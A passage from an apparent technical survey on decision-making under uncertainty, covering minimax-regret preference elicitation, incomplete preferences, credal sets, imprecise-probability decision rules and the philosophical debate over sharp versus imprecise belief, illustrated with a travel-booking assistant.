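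Under minimax regret, a new option can change the recommendation even if it is not itself recommended. Suppose a new cheap trip, worth 14 − 9w, goes on sale. It is worth 9.5 to a user with w = 0.5, which raises the largest regret of A to 4.5. The largest regret of C stays at 4, and that of the new trip is 5. The assistant therefore switches from A to C, although it has learned nothing new about the user and the prices of A and C have not changed. Under maximin or expected reward, adding an option never reverses the order of two others.

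### Reducing regret without learning the whole reward function

Minimax regret guarantees that if the recommended plan has a maximum regret of δ, no other plan can beat it by more than δ under any reward function in the set. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) uses this bound to choose a plan and to decide when to stop asking questions.

Their problem is to find a plan for a world with many states when the rewards are known only to satisfy some linear inequalities. Each plan can fail in infinitely many ways, one for every combination of a feasible reward function and a rival plan. Planning backwards one step at a time does not work either, because it would let an imagined adversary use a different reward function at each step. Regan and Boutilier instead build up a short list of challenges, each of which pairs one reward function with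 one rival plan:

1. Find the plan with the smallest maximum shortfall on the challenges listed so far.
2. Search the whole feasible set for the challenge on which this plan does worst.
3. If the shortfall there is no larger than the figure from step 1, stop, because the plan is optimal. Otherwise add the new challenge to the list and go back to step 1.

The travel assistant starts with an empty list, so suppose it tries C first. The worst challenge to C is a user with w = 1 who would have preferred A, which gives a shortfall of 4. With that challenge on the list, the assistant switches to A, which has zero shortfall for that user. The worst challenge to A is a user with w = 0.5 who would have preferred C, which gives a shortfall of 0.5. A is still the best choice with both challenges on the list, so the procedure stops there. No feasible user would lose more than 0.5 from A.

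Step 2 takes most of the computing time because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair, so the exact method is practical only for small problems. An approximation that allows these variables to take fractional values kept the average error in minimax regret well under 10%.

Regan and Boutilier tested the method on 20 random decision problems, each with 10 states, 5 actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. The learner started with a lower and an upper limit on every reward. Each question was whether one reward was above the midpoint of its interval, so either answer halved that interval. One strategy for choosing questions always picked the widest interval. The other gave more weight to rewards that would be collected often by the current plan or by the alternative plan that could outperform it by the most.

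With the second strategy, regret reached zero in under 100 questions on average, fewer than two per unknown reward. At that point, 67.8% of the total interval width remained, and the learner had asked nothing about most of the rewards. The learner usually had a nearly optimal plan within 50 questions and needed the rest to prove that it was good. The widest-interval strategy reduced the width to 15.6% of the original but lowered regret more slowly.

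The travel example shows why so much uncertainty can remain. The question "A or C?" cuts the range at about 0.56, and either answer makes the best trip certain, even though 89% of the range remains possible if the user says "A". The balanced question, which cuts the range at 0.75, may leave the best trip uncertain. If the user prefers the imaginary trip, w lies between 0.5 and 0.75 and the largest regret of A is still 0.5.

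The experiment also shows the effect of the decision rule separately from that of the representation. Regan and Boutilier ran maximin on the same intervals with the same two questioning strategies, and its plans lost far more reward under the true reward function than those of the regret-based learner. After the first few questions, the regret-based learner even had the better worst-case reward, because it asked more useful questions. In a second test, which allocated computing resources between two servers, the regret-based learner reduced regret almost to zero after 200 questions about 12% of the 900 state-action pairs, whereas the maximin learner's questions covered 68%.

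All the answers came directly from the true reward function, and Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work. Zero regret therefore proves a plan optimal only if every answer was correct and the true rewards lay within the starting limits.

### Unknown preferences and incomplete preferences

So far, the set has described the assistant's ignorance of the user's one true w. A set of utility functions can also describe a person who has no complete ranking. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, state both interpretations, in which people either cannot rank some alternatives or have complete preferences that an observer can identify only in part.

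Economists have long doubted that a rational person must be able to rank all options. In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern agreed that this assumption was doubtful and suggested that a theory without it would need a utility with many dimensions, but they did not develop such a theory. Aumann developed a theory without the assumption in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), using a single utility function that agrees with every ranking the person does have.

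Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, use a set of utility functions instead. They keep the other standard axioms, with a slightly stronger form of continuity, and prove that such a person has a closed, convex set U of utility functions for which

p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U

where p and q are gambles and E_p[u] is the expected utility of p. If the members of U disagree about two gambles, the person does not rank them. Complete preferences are the special case in which one utility function is enough.

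A person whose set contains every w from 0.5 to 1 prefers both A and C to B but does not rank A against C. Aumann's approach might represent this person by w = 0.75, which agrees with both rankings but also puts A above C. Dubra and colleagues object that the single function loses information, since nobody can recover the person's indecision from it. They add that a decision-maker may be a group, such as a coalition whose members each have their own utility function.

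*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) represents indecision about tastes by a set of utility functions with one probability distribution, and indecision about facts by a set of probability distributions. The first model fits a traveller who can't decide how much comfort matters, and the second fits one who can't judge how likely a delay is.

The assistant should behave differently under the two interpretations of a set. If the user has a true w, asking "A or C?" helps to find it. If the user has no complete ranking, a forced answer may be arbitrary, and narrowing the set in response would replace the user's indecision with a preference the assistant invented. Maximin and minimax regret are also harder to justify in this case. Multiplying one member of U by 10 doesn't change an incomplete preference, but it switched the regret-based recommendation from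 A to C. The assistant can rule out B for such a user, but the user's preferences give it no grounds for choosing between A and C.

Whether incomplete preferences are themselves a mistake is disputed. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth writes that he now thinks they imply a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some alternative by all of the agent's own standards. He had earlier written that an agent that keeps whichever of two pizzas it has, and never trades in either direction, need not be following such a strategy.

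This can happen to a traveller with the same set of utility functions. A coin toss decides whether the traveller holds C and may swap it for A, or holds A and may swap it for a trip worth 3 + 6w. Neither swap is an improvement for every w, so a traveller who accepts only swaps that are improvements for every w refuses both. But agreeing in advance to make either swap raises the expected reward by 0.25 at w = 0.5, by 1.5 at w = 1, and by an amount in between for every other w. The traveller can avoid the loss without ranking A against C, because this plan has a higher expected reward than refusing both swaps under every utility function in U. An assistant acting for this person should therefore compare complete plans, including what it will do after each outcome, before it accepts or refuses any single swap.

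## Credal sets: sets of probability distributions

A travel company might know from its records only that between 40% and 70% of its customers care more about comfort than price. A credal set represents this by containing every probability distribution that fits the records. With a single distribution, the company would have to pick one figure, and a feasible set would show only that both kinds of customer exist.

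Precise data can also determine a probability only to within a range. Suppose one survey finds that 70% of customers prefer comfort, another finds that 60% dislike night travel, and nobody has asked the same people both questions. The share who both prefer comfort and dislike night travel could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the general formula for such bounds and points out that choosing a single figure within them assumes a link between the two answers that the evidence does not support.

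### Lower and upper expectations

For a credal set K and an option x with reward r(x),

lower expectation of x = min over P in K of E_P[r(x)]

upper expectation of x = max over P in K of E_P[r(x)]

Suppose the travel assistant has not yet asked anything and cannot decide between two priors for w, the weight its user gives to comfort. One prior, with density 2w, makes comfort-lovers more probable, and the other, with density 2(1 − w), makes bargain-hunters more probable. Let K contain both priors and every mixture of them. The mean of w then lies between 0.33 and 0.67, so the expected value of A, the comfortable trip, lies between 3.3 and 6.7. B, the cheap trip, has the same range, and C, the compromise, lies between 5.3 and 5.7.

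The mixtures do not affect these bounds, because the expected value under a mixture lies between the expected values under the distributions it combines. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) considers only closed convex sets for this reason. This property also makes some infinite sets easy to handle. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (Caprio, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) uses sets with finitely many extreme members, meaning members that are not mixtures of others, and calculates lower and upper probabilities from those alone.

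Walley interprets the two bounds as prices. Miranda explains in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* that the lower expectation is the highest price at which an agent is willing to buy a gamble, and the upper expectation is the lowest price at which it is willing to sell. At prices in between, the agent need not do either. The earlier agent, which bought a ticket on w being above 0.5 only at 0.4 or less and sold it only at 0.6 or more, is an example. Its credal set contains the distributions that give this event a probability from 0.4 to 0.6.

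Walley requires the prices to avoid a sure loss, as de Finetti did, and also to be coherent. Prices are coherent if no combination of acceptable deals implies a better price than the agent has stated. Miranda illustrates coherence with a game-show contestant who draws a ball from an urn. The first prize pays 10,000 euros for green, 5,000 for red and nothing for black. The second pays nothing for green, 5,000 for red and 9,000 for black.

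Suppose the contestant will pay 5,000 for the first prize but will not sell the second for less than 6,000. Whichever ball comes out, selling the second prize for 5,000 leaves the contestant at least as well off as buying the first for 5,000, so the contestant should already be willing to sell the second for any price above 5,000.

Coherent lower expectations correspond one to one with closed convex sets of distributions. De Finetti's betting argument therefore leads to a credal set when the buying and selling prices of a bet are allowed to differ.

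### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that no single distribution can explain. In the version that Kosoy analyses, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. A bet on either colour from either urn pays $100 if that colour is drawn. People usually value red and black equally within an urn, but value both bets on the second urn less than the bets on the first.

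Suppose an agent values money linearly and has a single probability distribution for each urn. If it gives red a probability of p, the bet on red is worth 100p dollars and the bet on the other color is worth 100(1 − p) dollars. These values add up to $100, so they cannot both be below $50. If the agent instead gives red in the second urn a range of probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6, and values each bet at its lowest expected value over that range, both bets on that urn are worth $40. The bets on the known urn, where red has a single probability of 0.5, are still worth $50 each.

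Another version shows why an agent needs the whole set rather than just an interval for each event. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the opposite. With a credal set, the lower probabilities are 1/3 for red, 0 for blue, 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow", which fits both choices. The intervals for blue and for yellow both run from 0 to 2/3. An agent that stored only these intervals would not know that the two probabilities add up to 2/3, so it could not tell that "blue or yellow" has a known probability.

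The credal set produces these choices only with a cautious decision rule. A rule that permits any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set would allow a bet on either urn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some experiments find that people make these choices less often than researchers usually assume. Al-Najjar and Weinstein attribute the choices to a suspicion that whoever offers the bet has an advantage, and a model with precise probabilities can accommodate that suspicion.

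The urns do show that a credal set can separate two states of knowledge that a single distribution may treat alike. With a single distribution, the assistant valued D, the night journey, at 8.2 whether it knew the user was indifferent to night travel or had never asked. If it has never asked, it can instead admit every distribution between −1 and 1 for v, the user's taste for night travel. With the mean of w kept at 0.7, the value of D then ranges from −1.8 to 18.2. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, Levi writes that refusing to name a single number may come from a clear judgement that the evidence makes any precise number arbitrary.

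### Updating every member

The agent learns from an answer by applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set and keeping all the results. Suppose the user answers "A" to the question "A or B?" and errs 10% of the time. The table shows how this answer changes the two priors and their equal mixture, which is the uniform prior.

| Prior for w | Mean before | Probability it gave to the answer "A" | Mean after |
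|---|---|---|---|
| Density 2w | 0.67 | 0.7 | 0.76 |
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Density 2(1 − w) | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.56 |

The range of the mean narrows from 0.33–0.67 to 0.56–0.76. At every point in the new range, A is worth at least as much as B or C, so the assistant can book A without deciding which prior was right.

Walley's theory reaches the same result from prices. Let I_B equal 1 if event B happens and 0 if it does not. The lower expectation of a gamble f given B is the number μ that satisfies

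lower expectation of I_B × (f − μ) = 0

This is the generalised Bayes rule. When the lower probability of B is above zero, μ is unique and equals the smallest expected value of f after conditioning each distribution in the set on B.

The agent has to update each distribution in the set rather than the bounds on the probabilities. In Miranda's example, three horses, a, b and c, are due to race. The probability that a wins is at least 0.1, and the probability that either a or b wins is at least 0.4. The probability that b wins can be as high as 0.4, and one distribution in the set assigns 0.1 to a and 0.4 to b. If c drops out, the probability that a wins under this distribution becomes 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Dividing the original bounds gives 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, which is correct for one distribution in the set but too high as a lower bound for all of them.

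Updating does not always narrow the range of probabilities. Sometimes the range widens whichever outcome the agent observes, which is called dilation. Some sets are also so wide that no amount of evidence narrows them, which is called inertia.

### Between a posterior and a feasible set

A posterior is a credal set with one member, so its lower and upper expectations are equal, and the decision rules for credal sets reduce to maximising expected reward.

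A feasible set corresponds to the credal set of all distributions on it. One of those distributions puts all its weight on the reward function that is worst for a given option, so the option's lower expectation is its worst-case reward. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, notes that choosing by lower expectation then becomes ordinary maximin. Updating on answers also gives the same result for both. If the user never errs, conditioning on the answer "A" turns the set of all distributions on [0, 1] into the set of all distributions on [0.5, 1], which is the same cut as before. If the user sometimes errs, conditioning leaves the set of all distributions unchanged. For the same reason, the learner that kept only the support of its posterior still had the full range for w after a thousand questions.

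Most evidence about people falls between these limits. In *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018) argue that using maximin when the probabilities are partly known deliberately ignores information. They use a credal set to represent uncertainty about the facts and a set of utility functions to represent uncertainty about tastes. For example, a company's survey data may determine only part of what its customers prefer.

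A credal set differs from a hierarchical model, which is a distribution over distributions, because it assigns no weights to its members. Suppose the assistant gives each of its two priors a weight of one half. The weighted average is the uniform prior, and only that average matters to an agent that maximises expected reward. After the answer "A", the weights become 0.7 and 0.3, in proportion to how well each prior predicted the answer, and the mean of w is again 0.70. Adding weights therefore reduces the set to a single distribution. In Ellsberg's second urn, any symmetrical weighting of the possible mixes gives red a probability of 0.5, so an agent using the hierarchical model values the two urns equally.

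Caprio and colleagues consider credal sets better justified than hierarchical models. But a hierarchical model's weights are useful because they show which priors predicted the answers well. The generalised Bayes rule gives equal standing to the prior that gave the answer a probability of 0.3 and the one that gave it 0.7. A compromise is to drop members of the set whose likelihood is below a fraction α of the best member's. Löhr and colleagues use this rule to decide which distributions are plausible enough to include. With α = 0.5, the assistant would drop the density 2(1 − w) and the mixtures closest to it, since 0.3/0.7 is about 0.43. The lowest mean of w would rise from 0.56 to 0.61.

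### Three decision rules that disagree

With more than one distribution in the set, the options may have no agreed order. The main rules deal with this differently:

- **Gamma-maximin** chooses the option with the highest lower expectation.
- **E-admissibility**, Levi's rule, keeps each option that has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set.
- **Maximality**, Walley's rule, rejects an option only if some single rival has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set.

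*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, gives a small example in which all three disagree. The same example works with trips. Suppose the mean of w lies between 0.25 and 0.75, and the assistant can book A, B or a coach worth 4 to everyone.

| Option | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Gamma-maximin | E-admissibility | Maximality |
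|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 7.5 | rejects | keeps | keeps |
| B | 2.5 | 7.5 | rejects | keeps | keeps |
| Coach | 4 | 4 | chooses | rejects | keeps |

Gamma-maximin selects the coach because the coach has the highest worst-case expected value. E-admissibility rejects the coach because, whatever the mean of w is, either A or B is worth at least 5. Maximality compares options in pairs, and it keeps the coach because neither A nor B beats the coach under every distribution. A is worth less than the coach if the mean of w is below 0.4, and B is worth less if the mean is above 0.6.

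Adding a coin toss between A and B as an option would change this. The toss is worth 5 under every distribution, so maximality would reject the coach. Schervish and colleagues show that maximality and E-admissibility always agree if the agent may randomise freely and the credal set is closed. Gamma-maximin also prefers the toss, whose lower expectation is twice that of either trip. An expected-utility maximiser never values a random mixture above its better component, so gamma-maximin violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. If any one of the three rules favours each bet in a finite collection over not betting, those bets together cannot guarantee a loss.

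E-admissibility and maximality can leave several options open, and shrinking the set of distributions never adds to them. Gamma-maximin usually selects one option, even under complete ignorance. Troffaes considers it suitable for someone who cares only about the most pessimistic assessment. Levi's full theory also chooses among the E-admissible options, for example by comparing their worst cases. If the mean of w lay between 0.3 and 0.75, that step would select A, whose lower expectation is 3 against 2.5 for B, even though the coach's lower expectation is 4. An assistant could also show the user the remaining options and let them make the choice that Gamma-maximin would have made without consulting them.

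Whether convexity matters also depends on the decision rule. Suppose a credal set has two members, one with all its probability on w = 0.2 and the other with all its probability on w = 0.8. B is best under the first and A is best under the second, so C is not E-admissible. Adding all mixtures of the two makes C E-admissible, because C is best when the mean of w is near 0.5. Gamma-maximin chooses C with either set. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) treats two sets as equivalent if they have the same mixtures. This is reasonable for rules based on ranges of expected values, but it ignores the difference in E-admissibility.

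### Epsilon-contamination

A simple way to build a credal set is to start with one distribution and admit that it may be partly wrong. Let P₀ be the starting distribution and ε a number between 0 and 1. The epsilon-contamination set is

K = {(1 − ε)P₀ + εQ : Q is any distribution on the same hypotheses}

The lower expectation is easy to calculate because the worst Q puts all its weight on the worst case:

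lower expectation of x = (1 − ε) × E_P₀[r(x)] + ε × min r(x)

This is the ordinary expected reward at ε = 0 and the worst case at ε = 1. These bounds are coherent because, as Miranda notes, a weighted average of coherent lower expectations is also coherent.

Suppose the assistant's belief after an error-free answer "A" is uniform for w between 0.5 and 1. A is worth 7.5 on average and 5 at worst, while C is worth 5.75 on average and 5.5 at worst. Their lower expectations are

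A: 7.5(1 − ε) + 5ε = 7.5 − 2.5ε

C: 5.75(1 − ε) + 5.5ε = 5.75 − 0.25ε

They are equal when 1.75 = 2.25ε, so Gamma-maximin switches from A to C at ε = 7/9, or about 0.78. Below that point, A is better than C under every distribution in the set, and E-admissibility and maximality also allow only A. Above it, both rules allow A and C. The three rules therefore all choose A unless the assistant has very little trust in its uniform belief.

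ε could come from the agent's own prices, among other sources. For any event that is neither certain nor impossible, the upper probability in a contamination set exceeds the lower by exactly ε. An agent that buys the ticket on w at 0.4 and sells it at 0.6 therefore has an ε of 0.2 around a starting probability of 0.5.

A company that has learned the weights of many earlier customers can also set ε to the smallest value for which the set around its standard prior contains the distribution of those weights. This assumes that the next customer resembles the earlier ones. The method does not help with a customer whose wishes no value of w describes, because Q ranges only over hypotheses already in the space.

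Ideally, the set would also shrink as evidence accumulates. In the method of Löhr and colleagues, which uses a different kind of set, a distribution p stays in if

KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ log(1/α) / e

where p̂ is the best estimate from similar cases, e is the amount of evidence those cases supply, and KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Suppose half of ten comparable travellers liked night trains. With α = 0.1, the probability that the next one does lies between 0.20 and 0.80. With a hundred such travellers, the range narrows to between 0.39 and 0.61. Someone still has to choose α, although statistical theory links it to a confidence level when there is plenty of data.

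An assistant may not need an exact ε. The choice between A and C depends only on whether ε is below 7/9, and a rough judgement is enough to decide this.

It matters whether the doubt concerns the prior or the posterior. If the assistant contaminates its uniform prior on [0, 1] and then hears "A", the share of Q rises from ε to 2ε/(1 + ε) in any member whose Q lies entirely above 0.5, because such a Q gave the answer a higher probability than the uniform part did. The switch to C therefore comes at ε = 7/11, or about 0.64. A doubt of 10% about the prior becomes a doubt of up to 18% about the posterior.

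### Belief functions and possibility theory

A general credal set can require a lot of storage and computation. Belief functions and possibility theory use restricted kinds of credal set that are simpler to describe but still express more than a feasible set. Miranda lists belief functions and the lower probabilities of possibility theory among the special cases of Walley's theory.

A belief function spreads a total weight of 1 over sets of hypotheses, while an ordinary distribution spreads it over single hypotheses. Suppose the user says "A" and adds that they are 80% sure. The assistant can put a weight of 0.8 on the range of w from 0.5 to 1 and the remaining 0.2 on the whole range from 0 to 1. The probability that w is at least 0.5 then lies between 0.8 and 1. The 0.2 is not evidence for the cheap trip, whereas the earlier model with a 10% error rate assigned the remaining 0.1 to users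 who prefer that trip. Epsilon-contamination has the same structure, with a weight of 1 − ε spread over single values of w and ε on the whole range.

The same decision rules apply to the set of distributions compatible with the weights, and *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) defines E-admissibility this way. In this example, the lower expectation is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 for A and 0.8 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 5.4 for C, so Gamma-maximin selects C. A, B and C are all E-admissible because the compatible means of w range from 0.4 to 1.

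Possibility theory covers the case in which the weighted sets are nested, as they are here. It gives each hypothesis a degree of possibility between 0 and 1, and the upper probability of a set is the highest degree of any hypothesis in it. The answer "A" with 80% confidence gives a degree of 1 to every w of at least 0.5 and 0.2 to every w below that. The assistant stores one number per hypothesis, as it would for a distribution, but the numbers need not add up to 1.

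Sébastien Destercke and colleagues have used both theories to extend regret-based elicitation to users who state how confident they are in each answer. An uncertain answer makes some reward functions less possible without ruling them out, so the learner can continue even if answers contradict each other. If the user later answers "B" to the same question with 60% confidence, taking the lower of the two degrees of possibility for each w leaves 0.4 for the upper half of the range and 0.2 for the lower half. The assistant still leans towards comfort, and the drop in the highest degree from 1 to 0.4 shows that the answers conflict. With error-free cuts, the same two answers would leave at most the single point w = 0.5.

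## Whether imprecise belief is rational

A belief is precise if a single probability distribution represents it, and imprecise if representing it takes a set of distributions, called a credal set. Philosophers disagree about whether a perfectly rational agent would ever need a credal set. Some hold that an agent with unlimited memory and computing power would always have a single distribution, and that sets are at best a convenience for more limited agents. Others hold that some evidence is so weak that any agent would be wrong to adopt a single distribution.

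### The argument from thin evidence

The usual example comes from *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010), a paper critical of imprecise belief. A stranger pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Nothing seems to favour 54% over 18% or 91% as the probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and more computing power would not help.

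Walley and the philosopher James Joyce conclude that a rational agent should not settle on any one number here. Their argument has three premises:

1. Some evidence is too weak or ambiguous to favour one probability over its neighbours.
2. A rational agent's beliefs should be no more definite than its evidence.
3. A single distribution gives every event a definite probability, however little evidence the agent has.

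An agent with weak evidence should therefore hold a set. In Joyce's version, the set contains every distribution that is compatible with the evidence.

An opponent of the first premise might appeal to the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. But these probabilities depend on how one lists the possibilities. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* describes an urn of marbles in unknown colours. The probability of drawing black is 1/2 if the possibilities are "black" and "not black", and 1/11 if they are the eleven basic colour terms of English.

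The travel assistant has the same problem. Suppose its only information is that w, the weight its user gives to comfort, is between 0.5 and 1. Treating all values of w as equally likely gives a probability of 1/2 that w is above 0.75. The assistant could equally well describe the user by the ratio of the cheapness weight to the comfort weight, which is between 0 and 1. Treating all ratios as equally likely gives a probability of 1/3 that w is above 0.75.

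Joyce's example for the third premise is a coin of unknown bias, which Carr (2019) quotes in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*. A uniform distribution over the bias implies that the probability of fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses is exactly 17/101. This exceeds 1/6 by 1/606, so an agent with this distribution ought to prefer a bet on fewer than 17 heads to a bet that a fair die lands on one. Joyce doubts that anyone's evidence supports so specific a judgement. Similarly, a travel company with a uniform prior on the share of its customers who like night travel must assign probability 17/101 to fewer than 17 of the next 100 customers liking it.

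### The reply from precise probability

Defenders of single distributions answer that a spread-out prior already shows how little the agent knows. Suppose each user has a fixed chance of choosing the night train on any trip, and the assistant starts with a uniform distribution over that chance. The probability of a night train on the next trip is then 0.5 both for a new user and for one who took the night train on 50 of 100 earlier trips. One more night train raises the probability to 0.67 for the new user, but only to about 0.505 for the other. The distribution therefore reflects the amount of evidence through how much the next observation would change it.

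As with any posterior, this difference in stability affects which questions are worth asking, but not which booking the assistant should make if it has to book immediately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the difference therefore cannot justify preferring a bet on a coin known to be fair to a bet on a coin of unknown bias. A decision rule that favored stable probabilities could justify that preference, but it would depart from expected utility as much as a credal set does.

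Carr accepts that some evidence may be imprecise, but says an agent should respond by being uncertain about which probability the evidence supports. The agent can be uncertain about this and still have a precise probability for toothpaste. Carr also argues that sets are as arbitrary as single numbers. If the evidence doesn't single out 0.45, it doesn't justify a range of 0.2 to 0.8 over one of 0.2 to 0.80001 either.

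Carr considers three ways to defend the endpoints of a range of probabilities. Defenders of sets could accept several ranges as reasonable, but then several single numbers could be reasonable too. They could require the full range from 0 to 1 whenever the objective chance is unknown, but this would make almost every belief completely vague. Or they could blur the endpoints by giving some probabilities in the set more weight than others. Carr thinks this is the best defence, but the weights then amount to an ordinary distribution over what the evidence supports.

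Carr's objection counts against the claim that evidence selects exactly one set. It has less force against Walley's usual interpretation, in which a set is an incomplete description of someone's beliefs and its endpoints partly reflect how fully anyone has elicited those beliefs. A designer can use such a set to represent the priors they could not choose between. Carr deliberately leaves open which precise probability is rational, so a designer who follows her still has to pick one.

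### Two bets that guarantee a gain

Elga's argument against imprecise belief concerns action. He describes two bets on the same event, offered one right after the other to an agent who knows that both are coming. For the travel assistant, these could be two vouchers. The day voucher adds 15 to the user's reward if the user dislikes night travel and subtracts 10 if the user likes it. The night voucher does the reverse, so buying both adds 5 in either case.

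Let p be the probability that the user likes night travel. An assistant with a single value of p buys the day voucher if p is below 0.6 and the night voucher if p is above 0.4, so it always buys at least one. If the assistant instead has a range of values for p, from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of the day voucher runs from −5 to 12.5 and the expected value of the night voucher from −7.5 to 10. If it considers each offer separately, E-admissibility and maximality let it refuse both vouchers, although buying both is certain to be better than refusing both.

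Elga considers and rejects several ways out. The assistant could act on the midpoint of its range, 0.45, but then the range would serve no purpose. It could refuse the day voucher, narrow its range to 0.6–0.8 as a result, and then buy the night voucher, but by the same rule, people who put on a raincoat should become more confident that it will rain. Or the assistant could plan to buy the night voucher if it refuses the day voucher. Elga objects that the second offer, when it arrives, has the same consequences as it would for an assistant that never saw the first. An agent that cares only about consequences has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

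One decision rule, Gamma-maximin, passes his test. An assistant that follows it and has bought the day voucher will also buy the night voucher, since a certain 5 is better than a worst case of −5. If it refuses the day voucher, it will refuse the night voucher too and end up with 0. It can foresee this, so it buys both. Sahlin and Weirich made this point, and Elga (2012) concedes it in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, but adds that the rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

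Other defenders of imprecise belief question Elga's standard. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that Elga has not established his case against imprecise models. Bradley and Steele see nothing illegitimate in rules that permit refusing both bets without requiring it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also argue that Elga's reasoning would also rule out goods that nobody can rank against each other.

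The planning reply is stronger for an artificial assistant than Elga allows. His objection depends on the agent reconsidering when the second offer arrives, but a designer can build an assistant that chooses a complete plan and carries it out. Refusing both vouchers is worth 5 less than buying both under every distribution in the set, so E-admissibility and maximality both reject that plan if the assistant applies them to whole plans. This remedy works only if the assistant knows about the second offer when it answers the first.

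Vasco Grilo agrees with Elga's conclusion in a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post that links to Elga's paper and shares its title, *subjective probabilities should be sharp*. Grilo uses the conclusion to dismiss an argument that relies on imprecise probabilities to claim that impartial altruism never justifies preferring one action to another.

### Answers that widen the range

An ordinary questionnaire can produce dilation, in which the range of a probability widens whatever the agent learns. Suppose a company's records show that exactly half of its customers like night travel. The assistant's user has ticked one of two boxes on a form. The left box means "I like night travel" on one version of the form and "I dislike night travel" on the other. The company sent out the versions without regard to customers' preferences, and the assistant has no idea which one its user received.

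Let q be the probability that the left box means "like". Before seeing the form, every distribution in the assistant's set gives a probability of 0.5 that the user likes night travel. A tick in the left box changes this to q, and a tick in the right box changes it to 1 − q. Since q could be anything from 0 to 1, the probability goes from exactly 0.5 to that whole range, whichever box the user ticks.

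The philosopher Roger White treats such cases as evidence against imprecise belief. In his version, someone paints over the heads and tails markings on a fair coin and writes a statement on one side and its negation on the other, with the true one on the heads side. Seeing which statement lands face up seems irrelevant to whether the coin landed heads. White adds that an agent who knows that its range will soon be 0 to 1, whatever happens, should already have that range.

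White's first point holds only for an agent that considers the statement exactly as likely to be true as false. In the travel example, the tick is irrelevant only if q is 0.5, and the assistant has no reason to believe that it is. The reply to his second point is that the range leaves out part of the belief. Distributions with a high q make it probable that the user likes night travel after a left tick and improbable after a right tick, so the two resulting sets differ even though their ranges are the same. The tick carries information, but the assistant cannot interpret it without knowing which version of the form the user had. A second question whose answer it already knows would show which version that was.

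Dilation here requires a second unknown that affects what the answers mean. If the assistant knew how often users tick the wrong box, and the tick depended only on the user's taste for night travel, one answer would move both ends of the range up and the other would move both down, apart from ends already at 0 or 1, so neither answer could widen the range in both directions. In preference learning, the second unknown is often the response model. An assistant that does not know whether its user picks what they want or reliably picks the opposite is in the same position as one with an unlabelled form.

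Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, consider two ways to prevent dilation: changing the rule for updating the set, and restricting which initial sets are reasonable. In later work they reject dilation as a reason to change the updating rule. Giving up credal sets may not remove the phenomenon, since Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that a much broader class of theories allows rational agents to become less opinionated as they gather evidence.

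### When a free question looks harmful

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected reward of an agent with a single distribution. If the answer to a question can be any of E₁, E₂ and so on, then

Σ_k P(E_k) max_x E[r(x) | E_k] ≥ max_x Σ_k P(E_k) E[r(x) | E_k] = max_x E[r(x)]

The left side is the expected reward of asking first and then choosing the best option for each answer, and the right side is the expected reward of choosing without asking. The difference is the expected value of information, which is never negative because the agent can ignore the answer.

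The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected reward, updates by Bayes' rule, and faces the same options with the same rewards whether or not it asks. The last assumption fails if the question annoys the user or makes them want something new, so the information is not free. Similarly, learning the murderer's identity before reading a novel is not free, because it changes how much the reader will enjoy the book.

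Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with this result. The form illustrates the conflict. Suppose the user's taste for night travel, v, is either 1 or −1, and the mean of w is 0.7. Option D, the night journey, is worth 18.2 to a user who likes night travel and −1.8 to one who dislikes it. On average it is worth 8.2, compared with 7 for A, the comfortable trip. The assistant may open the form before it books without losing any reward. The table gives the expected reward of four plans for three values of q.

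| Plan | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the form closed and book D | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Open it and book A whatever it shows | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Open it, then book D after a left tick and A after a right tick | 2.6 | 7.6 | 12.6 |
| Open it, then book A after a left tick and D after a right tick | 12.6 | 7.6 | 2.6 |

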